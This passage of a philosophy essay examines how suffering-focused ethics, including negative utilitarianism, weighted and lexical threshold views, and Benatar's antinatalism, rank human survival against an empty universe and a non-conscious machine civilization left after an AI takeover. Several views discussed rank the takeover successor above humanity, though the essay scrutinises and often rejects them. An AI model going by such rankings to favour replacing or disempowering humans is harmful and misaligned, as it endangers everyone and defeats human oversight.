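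The machines may also have goals that they fail to reach. If two of them are trying to seize the same asteroid, at most one can succeed. If we ignore the takeover and assume that the machines' failures come to 5 units of frustration, the successor scores −5, which is worse than the empty universe but better than human survival. In a huge and fiercely competitive economy, the figure might be 500. This version of negative utilitarianism would then rank the successor last, below human survival, even though nobody in the machine world feels anything.

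### Can something want without feeling?

All this depends on whether the machines' goals are preferences of the kind that matter. *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness* (Mogensen, 2024) begins with an argument that they could be. On one influential theory of well-being, people's lives go better when they get what they want, and wanting doesn't have to be conscious. Mogensen wants a holiday in the Seychelles even when he isn't thinking about it. If something without consciousness could want things in this way, its life could presumably go better or worse. A negative utilitarian denies that getting what one wants is good in itself, but can still use the same argument to claim that frustrated desires would be bad for such a being.

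Mogensen thinks the simple argument proves too much, because it would also imply that companies matter for their own sake, which few people believe. Philosophers commonly define a desire as a state that moves its owner to bring something about, and companies have desires by that definition.

He therefore adopts a distinction from the philosophers L. W. Sumner and Chris Heathwood. A *behavioural* desire is a motivation to bring something about. An *attitudinal* desire involves finding the thing appealing, which Mogensen takes to mean having, or being disposed to have, some positive emotion or similar state towards it. Someone who politely leaves the last slice of pizza does what she is most strongly motivated to do, yet she seems to have given something up. On this distinction, that is because she was motivated to be polite but found the pizza appealing. Mogensen concludes that only attitudinal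 desires bear on how well a life goes.

If behavioural desires were enough, the machine civilization would be full of frustration, because its machines pursue goals and sometimes fail. If only attitudinal desires count, the machines need something like emotions, which they could have only if an emotion can exist without anyone experiencing it. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Mogensen describes a driver whose steering fails at 60 miles an hour. She focuses entirely on stopping the car and realises only afterwards that she has been screaming and digging her nails into the wheel. Perhaps she was terrified without feeling terrified. His interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that the driver is still a conscious being, and that something that has never been conscious might be unable to feel fear of any kind. Mogensen agreed that one could accept the example and still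 deny that such a thing has emotions. But he asked why emotions should require even the capacity for consciousness if they can occur without being experienced.

The example of the driver is weak evidence about machines because it is hard to tell whether her terror was outside her consciousness or only at the edge of it. Mogensen does not treat any such case as proof. Many theories of emotion also give a central role to tracking changes in one's own body, such as a racing heart. Mogensen thinks this may rule out emotions in most current language models, which have no body. Robots that monitored the condition of their own bodies would be stronger candidates, and a civilization with mines and space probes might well have some.

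Even machines with emotions might fail to reach their goals without anything bad happening to them. Mogensen distinguishes a life that merely lacks good things from one that contains bad things. He explains the bad things in terms of aversion, the negative counterpart of attitudinal desire. Aversion involves a negative emotion towards something, and a life contains something bad when what its subject is averse to comes about. On this account, a machine that hoped for an asteroid and lost it has missed a benefit, and a negative utilitarian doesn't care about missed benefits. The machine world would rank below the empty universe only if the machine were also averse to losing. Fehige's antifrustrationism reaches the same ranking much more easily because it treats any frustrated preference as bad, with or without aversion.

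On other views, the frustrated desires of non-conscious machines don't count. Lee, in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, argues that an entity can be better or worse off only if it is conscious. Smithies, in *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, sets a stricter condition, that a being matters morally only if it has some capacity for conscious feeling. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* raises the possibility that the desires relevant to welfare are essentially connected to experience, which could leave non-conscious machines with no welfare. If any of these positions is right, the machines have no frustrations that count, and the successor ties with the empty universe after all.

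A negative utilitarian could also count unfelt frustration but give it very little weight. Mogensen finds it intuitive, though he isn't sure, that the interests of a being without consciousness would matter little compared with those of a conscious one. If each unit of machine frustration counted for a thousandth of a human unit, the 500 units in the competitive economy would lower the successor's value by only 0.5, putting it back above human survival. It would still rank below the empty universe, as it would at any weight above zero.

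### Averages, and a division by zero

Chao's own theory ranks outcomes by the average frustration per individual. He prefers the average to the total because ranking by total frustration makes it wrong to have children, since almost everyone will have some preference frustrated. Under the average version, parents may have a child if they expect it to have less frustration than the average.

Ranking outcomes by average instead of total frustration can reverse the order of human survival and the successor. Suppose the 100 units of human frustration are spread over ten people, an average of 10 each, and the machines' 500 units, this time counted at full weight, are spread over a hundred machines, an average of 5. Human survival ranks higher on the total version because it contains a fifth of the frustration, but lower on the average version. The average version also implies that adding 990 machines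 that always got what they wanted would greatly improve the human world. The average would drop from 10 to 0.1, but none of the ten people would be any better off. This looks like a counterintuitive implication, although Chao writes that his theory "has no counter intuitive implications".

The average for the empty universe is zero frustrations divided by zero individuals, which is undefined, and Chao does not say what value to give it. Setting it to zero would make the empty universe at least as good as any other outcome, as on the total version. Leaving it undefined would mean that the theory cannot rank human survival as better than, worse than or equal to an empty universe. It also could not compare human survival with the successor if the machines have no preferences that count, because the successor's average would be undefined too.

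Critics object that negative utilitarianism prefers no world at all to a world whose only pain is a paper cut. Chao replies that this comparison makes no sense because it requires someone who doesn't exist to judge existence. But the person making the comparison exists now, and she can judge a world without being in it, much as she can judge whether it would be better for a forest to burn down after her death. If Chao's reply did work, it would also prevent negative utilitarians from saying that an empty universe is better than human survival, though he might accept that.

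## Do milder suffering-focused views give the same ranking?

Weighted views count happiness as well as suffering, but each unit of suffering counts *w* times as much as a unit of happiness, where *w* is some number above 1. If an outcome contains total happiness H and total suffering S, its value is

V = H − w × S

When *w* is 1, this is classical utilitarianism. The non-conscious successor and the empty universe score zero at every weight, so the weight affects only where human survival ranks.

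### The break-even weight

In the running example, human survival contains 1,000 units of happiness and 100 of suffering, so its value is 1,000 − 100*w*.

| Weight on suffering (*w*) | Value of human survival | Value of the successor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 0 |
| 3 | 700 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | −1,000 | 0 |

A view that gives suffering more than 10 times the weight of happiness ranks human survival below a world of unfeeling machines, as strict negative utilitarianism does. The threshold is 10 because total happiness is 10 times total suffering. A view that gives suffering less weight than that ranks survival first.

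The break-even weight depends on the mix of good and bad in humanity's future, not on how large that future is. If humanity lasted a thousand times as long with the same mix, the totals of good and bad would both grow a thousandfold and the ranking would still flip at 10. If medicine halved human suffering, the break-even weight would rise to 20. Adding the 1,000 units of suffering on farms to the original total would lower the break-even weight to about 0.9, and every weighted view would then favour the successor. If the takeover caused 20 units of suffering, the successor would score −20*w* and rank above survival only at weights over 12.5.

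A suffering-focused view can give some suffering more weight than the rest. Suppose that 10 of the 100 units are agony, and that someone weights agony at 100 and the other 90 units at 2. Human survival then scores 1,000 − 1,000 − 180 = −180. She hardly differs from a classical utilitarian about headaches and disappointments, but she still ranks the machines above humanity because of the agony, which is a tenth of the suffering.

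Ord doubts that weighted views make sense, because there is no obvious unit that measures both happiness and suffering. If a unit is a fixed amount of moral value, then a unit of each must count equally, and *w* is 1 by definition. If a unit is a fixed contribution to someone's well-being, a higher weight on suffering makes sense, but Ord objects that such views then oppose trades from which everyone gains. Vinding suggests measuring how intense the experiences feel, which would avoid both problems if a pleasure can be as intense as a pain.

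### What weights do people give?

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments on questions of this kind. The first divided 474 American participants into two groups. One group imagined a world of 1,000 people, some extremely happy, with experiences like falling in love, and the rest extremely unhappy, with experiences like torture. They said what percentage would have to be happy for the world's existence to be better than its non-existence. The average answer was about 76%, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one. The other group considered a world in which everyone had the same mixture of extreme happiness and unhappiness, and said people would have to be happy about 75% of the time.

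A ratio of three to one doesn't establish a weight of 3, because participants may have thought that torture is more intense than falling in love. In a later experiment with 278 people, Caviola and colleagues tried to rule this out by making both experiences mild and telling participants that the two were equally intense. They added that people in the imagined world would regard an hour of each, taken together, as neither good nor bad. The average requirement fell to about 62% happy people, or 60% happy time, which is roughly one and a half times as much happiness as suffering. The most common answer was 51%, the answer a classical utilitarian would give.

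Oddly, the requirement of 60% happy time means that the average participant would have to prefer that a world where everyone is happy 55% of the time not exist, even though each inhabitant considers her own life better than nothing. Ord's complaint evidently applies to many ordinary people as well as to negative utilitarians.

In the running example, happiness makes up 91% of the total, so someone with the average participant's weights would strongly prefer human survival to the successor. But the example's figures are invented, and real lives may contain a worse mix of happiness and suffering. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the surveyed asymmetry to the life evaluations in the World Happiness Report, an annual comparison of well-being across countries, and gets a negative total. That result depends on the score at which a life stops being worth living, which is disputed.

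Another of the experiments suggests that the survey answers don't show how much weight people give suffering relative to happiness. Its 356 participants saw a scale from −100 for the worst suffering imaginable to +100 for the greatest bliss, with mild experiences at −1 and +1. If the happy people are at +100 and the unhappy ones at −1, a classical utilitarian needs only about 1% of the population to be happy for happiness to outweigh suffering, but participants wanted 62%. With the happy people at +1 and the unhappy ones at −100, a classical utilitarian needs more than 99%, but participants wanted only 82%. Read as weights, the first answer gives suffering about 160 times the weight of happiness and the second gives it less than a twentieth. Participants seem to have started from a rough majority of happy people and adjusted it a little for intensity.

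The asymmetry also disappeared when researchers asked 157 participants about adding one person to a world of a million people in a neutral state. Participants thought an extremely happy person would improve it about as much as an extremely unhappy one would make it worse. In *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, Bruers (2025) praises the research but notes that these results seem to contradict each other and that framing effects are hard to avoid in such surveys. In *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, the Center for Reducing Suffering calls the general pattern a weak asymmetry, which seems about right.

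Very few participants appear to give happiness no value. The economist Spears asked people about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Caviola and colleagues report that nearly 75% considered both the child's possible suffering and possible happiness relevant, while only 15% considered just the suffering relevant.

People become much more reluctant when they imagine causing the suffering themselves. The psychologists Rozin and Royzman asked 14 people about a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten other people a minute of equally intense pleasure. All 14 refused to press it, and 13 said no number of beneficiaries would change their minds. Caviola and colleagues point out that this measures what people are willing to do, not which outcomes they think are better. Someone might refuse to hurt a stranger to benefit a crowd and still be glad that both exist.

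### Suffering that nothing outweighs

The 13 people who would never press the button might instead hold a lexical threshold view, on which no finite weight is large enough for the worst suffering. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, gives this view an exact form. He assumes a ranking of whole lives by how well they go, with a zero point above which a life is worth living. The view is then that some lives are so terrible that adding even one of them to a population makes things worse, no matter how many good lives come with it or how good they are. If X is any population, Y is any group of people with lives worth living, and T is one tortured life, then

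X is better than X + Y + T

The definition concerns lives that are terrible as a whole, so a thousand broken legs, or an hour of agony in a long and happy life, need not matter in this way.

Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* (1973) may make the view attractive. Omelas is a city of festivals and contented citizens, but in a small room beneath it a starved child sits in its own excrement. If anyone rescued the child, all the city's happiness would vanish. The citizens know this, and most accept it, but a few leave and never return. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Mogensen says that readers who sympathise with those who leave might naturally conclude that no amount of bliss can make up for some suffering.

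Mogensen argues that the story doesn't support this conclusion. Walking away doesn't help the child, so it makes more sense as a refusal to take part in a wrong than as an attempt to improve the world. The wrong is that the citizens are using the child for their own benefit. To test this, Mogensen imagines that the child lives in a distant country and that the city's joy doesn't depend on the child's misery, but would be lost in the effort to relieve it. He then no longer has the intuition that the joy cannot justify the misery. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld, considering a similar case from William James, reports that he still has the intuition.

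A reader who would rescue the child no matter what the city lost can still reject the lexical threshold view. If the child's life is bad enough, the view implies that it would be better if nobody in Omelas had ever been born. Many people who would give up a great deal to help a child in misery would hesitate to accept that.

### From two plausible premises to a lexical threshold

Mogensen's main argument does not rely on stories like this. It starts with three assumptions about how "better than" works.

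- *Completeness*: of any two populations, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- *Transitivity*: if a first population is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- *Separability*: people who are the same in both outcomes make no difference to which is better. Adding the same lives to both sides of a comparison, or removing them, leaves the ranking unchanged.

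Mogensen then adds two premises about value. The first is that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are barely not worth living. As an example of a life barely not worth living, he describes someone who is always in a stupor and feels nothing except an occasional, slightly irritating buzz. The obvious way to deny this premise is to accept that ten billion long lives of constant agony would be better than a large enough population of people like her. The philosopher Tim Mulgan calls this the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion.

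The second premise is that enough lives not worth living can always outweigh any group of good lives, even if the good lives are splendid and the bad ones are only barely bad. Adding both groups to the world would then make it worse.

The proof first shows that a single tortured life must be worse than any number of barely bad ones.

1. Suppose it isn't. Then, by completeness, one tortured life is at least as good as some number of barely bad lives, say a million.
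2. Add another tortured life to both sides. By separability, two tortured lives are at least as good as one tortured life and a million barely bad ones.
3. Return to the comparison in step 1 and add a million barely bad lives to both sides. One tortured life and a million barely bad ones are at least as good as two million barely bad ones.
4. By transitivity, two tortured lives are at least as good as two million barely bad ones.
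5. Repeat this until ten billion tortured lives are at least as good as ten million billion barely bad ones. If ten billion is the number in the first premise, that premise rules this out, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

The rest of the proof brings in the good lives.

6. Take any population and add any group of people with splendid lives. By the second premise, adding enough barely bad lives as well would make the result worse than adding nobody.
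7. Replace all those barely bad lives with one tortured life. By step 5 and separability, the result is worse still.
8. By transitivity, adding the splendid lives together with one tortured life is worse than adding nobody, which is the lexical threshold view.

### A world without sentient life

If humanity survives, it will add many good lives, but almost certainly also at least one tortured life that falls below the threshold. The successor and the empty universe would add no such life, so the lexical threshold view ranks both above human survival. A takeover would shorten the lives of people alive today, but this would not change the ranking if those lives were still worth living as a whole. A takeover that tortured people would count heavily against the successor.

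The view therefore agrees with strict negative utilitarianism about these outcomes, but minor suffering would not produce that ranking on its own. A future full of minor injuries and heartbreak could still rank first if nobody in it lived a tortured life.

In *Would extinction be so bad?*, the philosopher Crisp (2021) takes the conclusion seriously. He imagines an asteroid that will end all life on Earth unless someone deflects it. He writes that extinction would be bad for many people, since their lives are good for them, but that continued existence would also bring vast suffering to humans and to the far more numerous animals. To compare the two, he borrows a test from the philosopher C. I. Lewis and imagines living through every pleasure and pain that will occur if the world continues. He would not readily accept the chance to do so.

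Large numbers make the test hard to apply, so he narrows it to a choice between ceasing to exist immediately and an hour of torture by electric shock followed by any amount of pleasure. He thinks it "not unreasonable" to believe that no amount of good could outweigh that hour. If that belief is correct, the best outcome would be for the asteroid to hit.

Crisp suspects that people consider extinction terrible partly because they fail to grasp what agony is like. Jacobo Timerman, who was tortured in Argentina, concluded that the pain was impossible to convey. The writer Harriet Martineau, who suffered terribly from a tumour, found during a remission that she couldn't remember her pains. These accounts are good reason to distrust anyone who casually says that an hour of torture would be worth it. But they also make it hard to trust the opposite answer, since someone who can't imagine the hour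 can't know that nothing would make up for it. A torture survivor who is glad to have lived has some claim to know that her life was worth it, even if her memory of the pain has faded.

Crisp's threshold is also much easier to reach than Mogensen's. An hour of torture is enough, however well the rest of the victim's life goes, and many people have already suffered that much. Crisp claims only that extinction might be good, and that philosophers should therefore think harder about it.

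### Giving up a premise

Mogensen considers the lexical threshold view's apparent support for extinction to be its greatest drawback. He examines the drawbacks of rejecting each step of the argument, but does not say that anyone should accept the view.

He can't take giving up transitivity seriously. Giving up separability would make the value of adding people depend on people who are unaffected by the addition. Average views such as Chao's have this consequence, since whether a new life raises the average depends on how well all other lives go, including those of the long dead. Derek Parfit objected that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children."

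Completeness is easier to doubt, because some populations may be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to one another. But the proof needs completeness only to get from many tortured lives to one. Without it, the other assumptions still imply that some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, makes things worse whatever good lives come with them. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10²⁸ future people. With that many people, the expected number of tortured lives would exceed ten billion if each person's chance of living one were above one in a billion billion.

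Someone who gives up the first premise can accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion and hold that enough people hearing an irritating buzz would be worse than ten billion people in agony. Some specialists see nothing repugnant in this. They could instead say that the two populations can't be compared, but that requires giving up completeness as well. They would then have to conclude that, if the future contained enough tortured lives, it would not be worse for all sentient life to disappear at once, however many blissful people would otherwise have lived. This is only a little milder than the original conclusion.

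Anyone who gives up the second premise must believe that some lives are so good that they can justify any number of barely bad ones. Mogensen describes a theory that scores each life with two numbers, the first for what is deep and important, such as autonomy or meaning, and the second for trivial pleasures and pains. To compare populations, one adds up each number across all lives and looks at the second total only if the first totals are equal. A wonderful life might score (1, 0) and a barely bad one (0, −1). One wonderful life and a trillion barely bad ones then total (1, −1,000,000,000,000), which ranks above an empty world's (0, 0). If a tortured life scores (−1, 0), two wonderful lives are enough to outweigh it, and the lexical threshold view is false. Nebel's *Totalism Without Repugnance* develops a more refined theory with a similar purpose.

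Rejecting the second premise could also change how animals affect the ranking. There are around ten thousand trillion ants, and American farms raise nearly nine billion chickens for meat each year. Mogensen thinks many such animals may have lives that are just barely not worth living. Animal suffering could easily outweigh everything good in human life, unless the best human lives have a value that no number of barely bad lives can outweigh. He told 80,000 Hours that people should be suspicious of reasoning that relies on such a value because it is "awfully convenient for us".

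Of these options, giving up the second premise seems to preserve most of what people believe. It lets them reject both the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion and Parfit's original Repugnant Conclusion, that a huge population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. But a mother with a splendid life would then have to be able to justify a trillion others whose lives were not worth living, and this would be hard to explain to them.

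### Keeping the premises

Mogensen also describes two ways to accept the lexical threshold view without favouring extinction. The first is to set the threshold at suffering so extreme that no life will ever reach it. His argument shows only that a threshold exists, not where it lies. Human survival could then rank above the successor if the future contained enough happiness. However, a threshold chosen for this purpose looks arbitrary, and much of the view's appeal comes from real cases of extreme suffering. Someone who accepted the view after thinking about actual victims of torture would have to conclude that none of their lives was bad enough to reach the threshold.

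The second response is to look for reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on which outcome is better, as the philosophers Samuel Scheffler and Johann Frick have done. Such reasons may count against creating a world of unfeeling machines, but that world still ranks above human survival.

In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Mogensen said he suspected that extinction "would be a very bad thing", though the arguments should make people somewhat less sure of it. He thought humanity might end its worst treatment of animals, much as it prohibited slavery almost everywhere, and noted that an asteroid or a hostile AI would probably destroy wild animals too. These are reasons to doubt that extinction would be good for animals, but they don't rebut the lexical argument, because a much kinder future would still rank below the successor if it contained a single tortured life.

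### Small chances of terrible lives

So far the tortured life has been certain or nearly certain. Lexical views are harder to defend when it is only possible. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, describes three ways of extending them to uncertain outcomes and finds all three unsatisfactory.

One approach is to give absolute priority to avoiding any chance of a tortured life. A threshold that no life is expected to reach would then not help, because the chance of reaching it is never quite zero. The successor would also rank below the empty universe, since nobody can be certain that its machines feel nothing. And when every option carries some risk, tiny differences in risk would determine the ranking. A drab future with a 1% chance of containing a tortured life would rank above a glorious one with a 1.0001% chance.

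At the other extreme, the priority might apply only when a tortured life is completely certain. Nothing about the future is that certain, so the priority would never apply, and someone with this view would rank human survival as if there were no threshold.

The remaining option is to ignore risks below some limit, say 1%. Suppose that each birth carries a one-in-a-million chance of a tortured life. Each birth is then well within the limit, but after ten million births the chance that at least one person has lived such a life is over 99.99%. It would therefore be acceptable to create each person but not the human future made up of those births. Huemer argues that this violates the plausible principle that if each of two choices is appropriate whether or not one makes the other, making both is appropriate.

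One could apply the limit to all the choices together. Huemer objects that if a country did this to avoid punishing innocent people, it would have to demand stronger proof with each trial it held. Similarly, whether one more birth was acceptable would depend on how many other people had already had children.

One could instead limit the risk to each individual, rather than the risk that somebody will suffer. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a just war either by shooting a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian or by letting a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. If the limit is 10% for each person, the soldier may not shoot the man but may let the computer destroy a city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces a risk of exactly 10%.

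*Moral priorities under risk* (2020) defends lexical theories against objections of this kind and argues that these theories can give satisfactory guidance. If the objections succeed, they also count against Mogensen's first premise, which gives tortured lives absolute priority over barely bad ones. They would also threaten theories that reject his second premise, since on those theories a tiny chance of one wonderful life might justify any number of barely bad ones.

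Huemer recommends giving every consideration a finite weight and multiplying it by its probability. Someone who wanted to stay close to the lexical threshold view could decide that one tortured life is as bad as a billion good lives are good. A one-in-ten-billion chance of a tortured life would then count against having a child only as much as a tenth of a good life counts in favor, and she could accept that risk to have a child who would probably be happy. But if she expected more than one tortured life for every billion good ones, she would still rank a world of non-conscious machines above human survival.

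## Do antinatalists favour any route to a world without people?

Weighted and lexical threshold views rank human survival by comparing the happiness in it with the suffering. In *Better Never to Have Been*, David Benatar reaches a similar ranking by asking how coming into existence affects a person. He argues that it always harms her, however well her life goes, and that it would be better if there were no more people. But he shares the common assumption that death harms the person who dies, and he thinks killing is wrong for the ordinary reasons. He therefore prefers a world without people but objects to many ways of bringing it about.

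### The asymmetry

Benatar's *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012), a reply to his critics, compares a scenario in which a person, X, exists with one in which X never exists.

| | X exists | X never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present: bad | Absent: good |
| Pleasure | Present: good | Absent: not bad |

The bottom right cell depends on the claim that someone who never exists can't be worse off without pleasure. By contrast, if a child has to stay at home while her friends go to the fair, the absence of her pleasure is bad because she exists and is worse off without it.

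The argument then compares the two scenarios one row at a time.

1. X's pain is bad and its absence is good, so never existing has an advantage over existing.
2. X's pleasure is good for X, but its absence is not bad if X never exists, so existing has no advantage over never existing.
3. Never existing therefore has an advantage, and existing has none to set against it.
4. Coming into existence is therefore always a harm.

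The amounts of pleasure and pain make no difference to Benatar's argument. The philosopher David Boonin, a critic of the argument, imagines a Lucky Child who will have a million units of pleasure and only 100 of pain. For Benatar, the 100 units count against existing, and the million are no gain over never having existed. The argument doesn't apply to a life without any pain, but Benatar thinks even that life would be no better than never existing.

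When Benatar calls absent pain "good", he means that its absence is better than the pain, judged by the interests of the person who would have felt it. He doesn't mean that a planet without people has something pleasant about it.

The asymmetry doesn't show how great the harm is, so Benatar argues separately that human lives are much worse than people believe. People tend to remember good experiences more readily than bad ones, get used to misfortune, and judge their lives against those of others who have the same troubles. The harm also multiplies, because if every couple has three children, the first couple will have 88,572 descendants within ten generations.

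### Is absent pleasure really no loss?

Critics have focused on the bottom right cell. If the absence of pain can be good when nobody exists to enjoy it, the absence of pleasure could presumably be bad when nobody exists to miss it. The philosopher Skott Brill argues that if pleasure is good in itself, its absence must at least be worse than its presence. Existing would then have an advantage over never existing, and whether it harmed the Lucky Child would depend on how much pleasure and pain the child's life contained.

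Benatar replies that "pleasure is good in itself" can mean either that it is good for beings who exist to have pleasure, or that it is good for there to be beings who have it. He accepts only the first claim. Against the second, he imagines "shmersons", creatures who would get great pleasure from putting their fingers in their ears. No shmersons exist, and he finds it bizarre to suppose that the world is worse for lacking their pleasure.

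Benatar also compares two people, Sick and Healthy. Sick often falls ill but recovers quickly, while Healthy cannot recover quickly but never falls ill. Quick recovery is good for Sick, but it gives him no advantage over Healthy. Brill objects that quick recovery is good only as a means to something else, whereas pleasure is good in itself. Benatar answers that he needed only an example of a good whose absence deprives nobody. But quick recovery is worthless to Healthy because it is a remedy for illness, which he never has. The comparison is convincing if pleasure is also a remedy, as Epicureans and Gloor's tranquilists believe, and much less convincing if pleasure is more than relief.

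Benatar says that his argument doesn't depend on this comparison. His main support for the asymmetry is that it explains four common judgements:

- People have a duty not to create someone who would be miserable, but no duty to create someone who would be happy.
- It is strange to have a child for the child's own sake, but not strange to avoid having one because the child would suffer.
- Parents can regret, for a suffering child's sake, that they had her. Nobody can regret, for the sake of a happy child who never existed, that they didn't.
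- It makes sense to be sad about people suffering in a distant country, but not about the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

Rivka Weinberg explains these judgements differently. She suggests that people have obligations only to those who do or will exist. A miserable child who is created suffers, but nobody loses anything when a happy child is not created. Benatar objects that she considers only what happens when people fail in the supposed duties to avoid creating miserable children and to create happy ones. When people fulfil these duties, the miserable child never exists and so gains nothing, while the happy child exists and benefits. He argues that Weinberg's view needs a reason to count only the failures, and he thinks his asymmetry provides it.

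Boonin proposes that, other things being equal, it is wrong to make a choice that leaves some actual person worse off. Benatar accepts that this principle helps explain why there is a duty in one case and not in the other. But the principle is about wrong actions, while the remaining judgements are about reasons and regrets, and someone can regret not doing something she had no duty to do.

Even if Benatar has the best explanation of all four judgements, his conclusion is open to doubt. Spurrett (2011), in *Hooray for Babies*, says the most natural objection is that the good things in many lives can outweigh the pain. Benatar allows this kind of weighing within a life that has already begun, but not as a reason to begin one. Yet a mother can agree that her daughter's future joys gave her no reason to have a daughter, and still think that those joys make up for her daughter's pains. Joys might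 cancel pains without giving anyone a reason to create more joy. A happy life would then be neither better nor worse than no life, and having a child who would be happy would do her no harm.

### Lives worth starting and lives worth continuing

Benatar argues that it is better never to have existed, but he denies that people now alive would therefore be better off dead. He points out that "a life worth living" can mean a life worth starting or a life worth continuing, and he applies different standards to each. On his view no life is worth starting, although many are worth continuing. Most people think it would be better not to create a child who will lack a limb, but hardly anyone thinks that losing a limb makes life not worth continuing. Unlike those who have never existed, people who exist usually have a strong interest in going on living.

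He compares this to marking students' work. A teacher can mark every essay against a perfect score of 100 and still require a much higher mark for a first than for a pass. Similarly, only a perfect life would be worth starting, but a life that falls far short of perfect can still be worth continuing.

On the deprivation account, death is bad because it deprives people of the good things they would otherwise have had. Epicureans deny that death harms the person who dies. Benatar thinks the debate has reached an impasse, but he doesn't think his case depends on winning it. If the Epicureans are right, everyone must accept that killing a person does not harm her, whatever they think about having children.

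Leak (2026) argues in *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?* that Benatar can't avoid the conclusion even if death deprives people of good things. Death also spares them bad things, so whether it is bad for someone overall depends on the balance of good and bad that lay ahead. If even the best lives are as poor as Benatar claims, that balance will be negative for most people.

Benatar has said that thinking well of one's life can make it better. Leak gives the example of someone whose future would be worth −20 units without her cheerful outlook, which adds 30. Her future is then worth 10, so death would be bad for her. But Leak thinks Benatar describes most lives as too bad for a cheerful outlook to make this difference.

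In later work, Benatar suggested that death is also bad because it annihilates the person, apart from anything it takes away. One piece of evidence is the philosopher Frances Kamm's example of a man who can spend part of his life in a coma and then live out the rest exactly as he otherwise would. The coma gives him no extra experiences, but he might choose it just to delay his death. Leak replies that this shows only a preference, perhaps caused by fear, and that the man would do better to refuse the coma if refusing brought him slightly more of the good things in life.

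Leak draws the line between lives that are and aren't worth continuing at the point where the good ahead exactly balances the bad. Benatar does not have to accept this, because he thinks that a life can contain serious harm and still be worth continuing, and that the line depends partly on how valuable continued life is and how great a harm death is. But the worse he makes ordinary lives sound, the more he has to rely on this reply. The simplest solution is to conclude that he makes them sound too bad. Most people are glad to be alive, and anyone who says that nearly all of them are mistaken needs better evidence than a list of biases. In any case, Leak asks only whether death is good or bad for the person who dies, and no answer to that would permit killing people who want to live.

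### Dying-extinction and killing-extinction

Benatar distinguishes two ways a species can end. In a killing-extinction, something kills its members until none remain. In a dying-extinction, its members live out their natural lives and nobody replaces them. The two can overlap, as when hunters kill so many animals that the survivors cannot keep up their numbers.

Benatar wants extinction to come about through people ceasing to have children. He objects to killing-extinction because it cuts lives short, adding an early death to the other harms a person suffers. If people did the killing, they would also be doing wrong. A natural death at the end of a full life may be sad, but nobody has wronged the person who dies.

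Benatar sees nothing bad about being extinct, as distinct from going extinct. Nobody would be there to suffer from the absence of people, and those who might have lived would have escaped a harm. Some people regret the prospect of a universe with less variety and without moral agents or rational thought. Benatar asks whether the world is better for containing six-legged animals, and whether seven-legged ones would improve it further. He suspects that people value a world with rational beings because they are rational beings themselves. Even if he is wrong, he thinks it "highly implausible" that variety, moral agency and rational thought could outweigh the suffering in human life.

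He also concludes that, other things being equal, extinction should come sooner rather than later. Humanity will have a last generation whenever it ends, and that generation will probably suffer much the same hardships, so delay only adds the generations in between.

### The last generation

Those hardships are the main drawback of dying-extinction. The last people would have no future generations to carry on what they cared about. They would also grow old in a society that was gradually breaking down, with no younger people to grow food, run hospitals or bury the dead.

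Benatar asks whether making life less bad for people already alive could justify having a few more children. In a phased extinction, people would have fewer children in each of a few generations, so that far fewer people would be alive at the end. He compares a population that stops having children immediately with one that has them at about 75% of the replacement rate. The second population's children make life less bad for many of the people already alive, but on his view each child is seriously harmed by coming into existence.

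One way to decide is to choose the course that causes the least total harm. Suppose an immediate stop would leave a billion people to grow old amid the collapse, while a phased extinction would leave only ten million to do so but would create five billion people along the way. Phased extinction would spare 990 million people the collapse, but it would cause less total harm only if the collapse would have made each of them worse off by more than five times the average harm of a whole new life. These figures are invented, but they show why someone who thinks every life is a serious harm would find phased extinction hard to justify.

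Another way to decide is to ask whether people may create children to ease their own old age. Benatar compares this with taking a healthy kidney from someone without consent, which is wrong even if the recipient gains more than the donor loses. If there is a similar duty not to create people, a phased extinction might be wrong even if it reduced the total harm. A less strict version of the duty would allow it if it reduced the harm by a great deal. Benatar doesn't choose between these approaches, and he says it is unclear whether the real world would meet the conditions of either the total approach or the less strict duty.

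Quillette's *The Anti-Natalist Paradox* (2018) criticizes Benatar for treating the last people as statistical units in a diagram, when they would have very unequal access to the essentials of life. The criticism is fair, since a rich country might import carers for a while and a poor one could not. Benatar acknowledges that it may matter how harm is distributed, but he doesn't ask who would bear most of it.

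If machines could grow food and run hospitals, the last people could live in comfort without needing to create children to look after them. The last people would still have to face the end of everything they had hoped would continue.

### The three outcomes

Benatar ranks an empty universe above human survival. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, observes that antinatalists hold this view even if the additional people would be happy and their existence would make things no worse for anyone else. A non-conscious successor ranks equally with the empty universe, because machines without experience cannot suffer harm. They could preserve a kind of rational deliberation and a great deal of variety, but Benatar doubts that either has any value when nobody benefits.

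Benatar's asymmetry applies to every sentient being, so it would also count against creating conscious machines. On his view, a civilization of machines that felt nothing would be better than one of blissful machines that each suffered briefly. Bostrom objected to his uninhabited society because it lacked conscious beings, but on Benatar's view that lack makes it better.

So far, Benatar agrees with strict negative utilitarianism. But strict negative utilitarians give happiness no value in itself, whereas Benatar thinks pleasure is good for people who exist and losing it can be bad for them. He would therefore have a reason to save the inhabitants of Ord's utopia from a life of muzak and potatoes. On strict negative utilitarianism, a painless takeover harms no one, but Benatar would say that billions of people had lost the rest of their lives.

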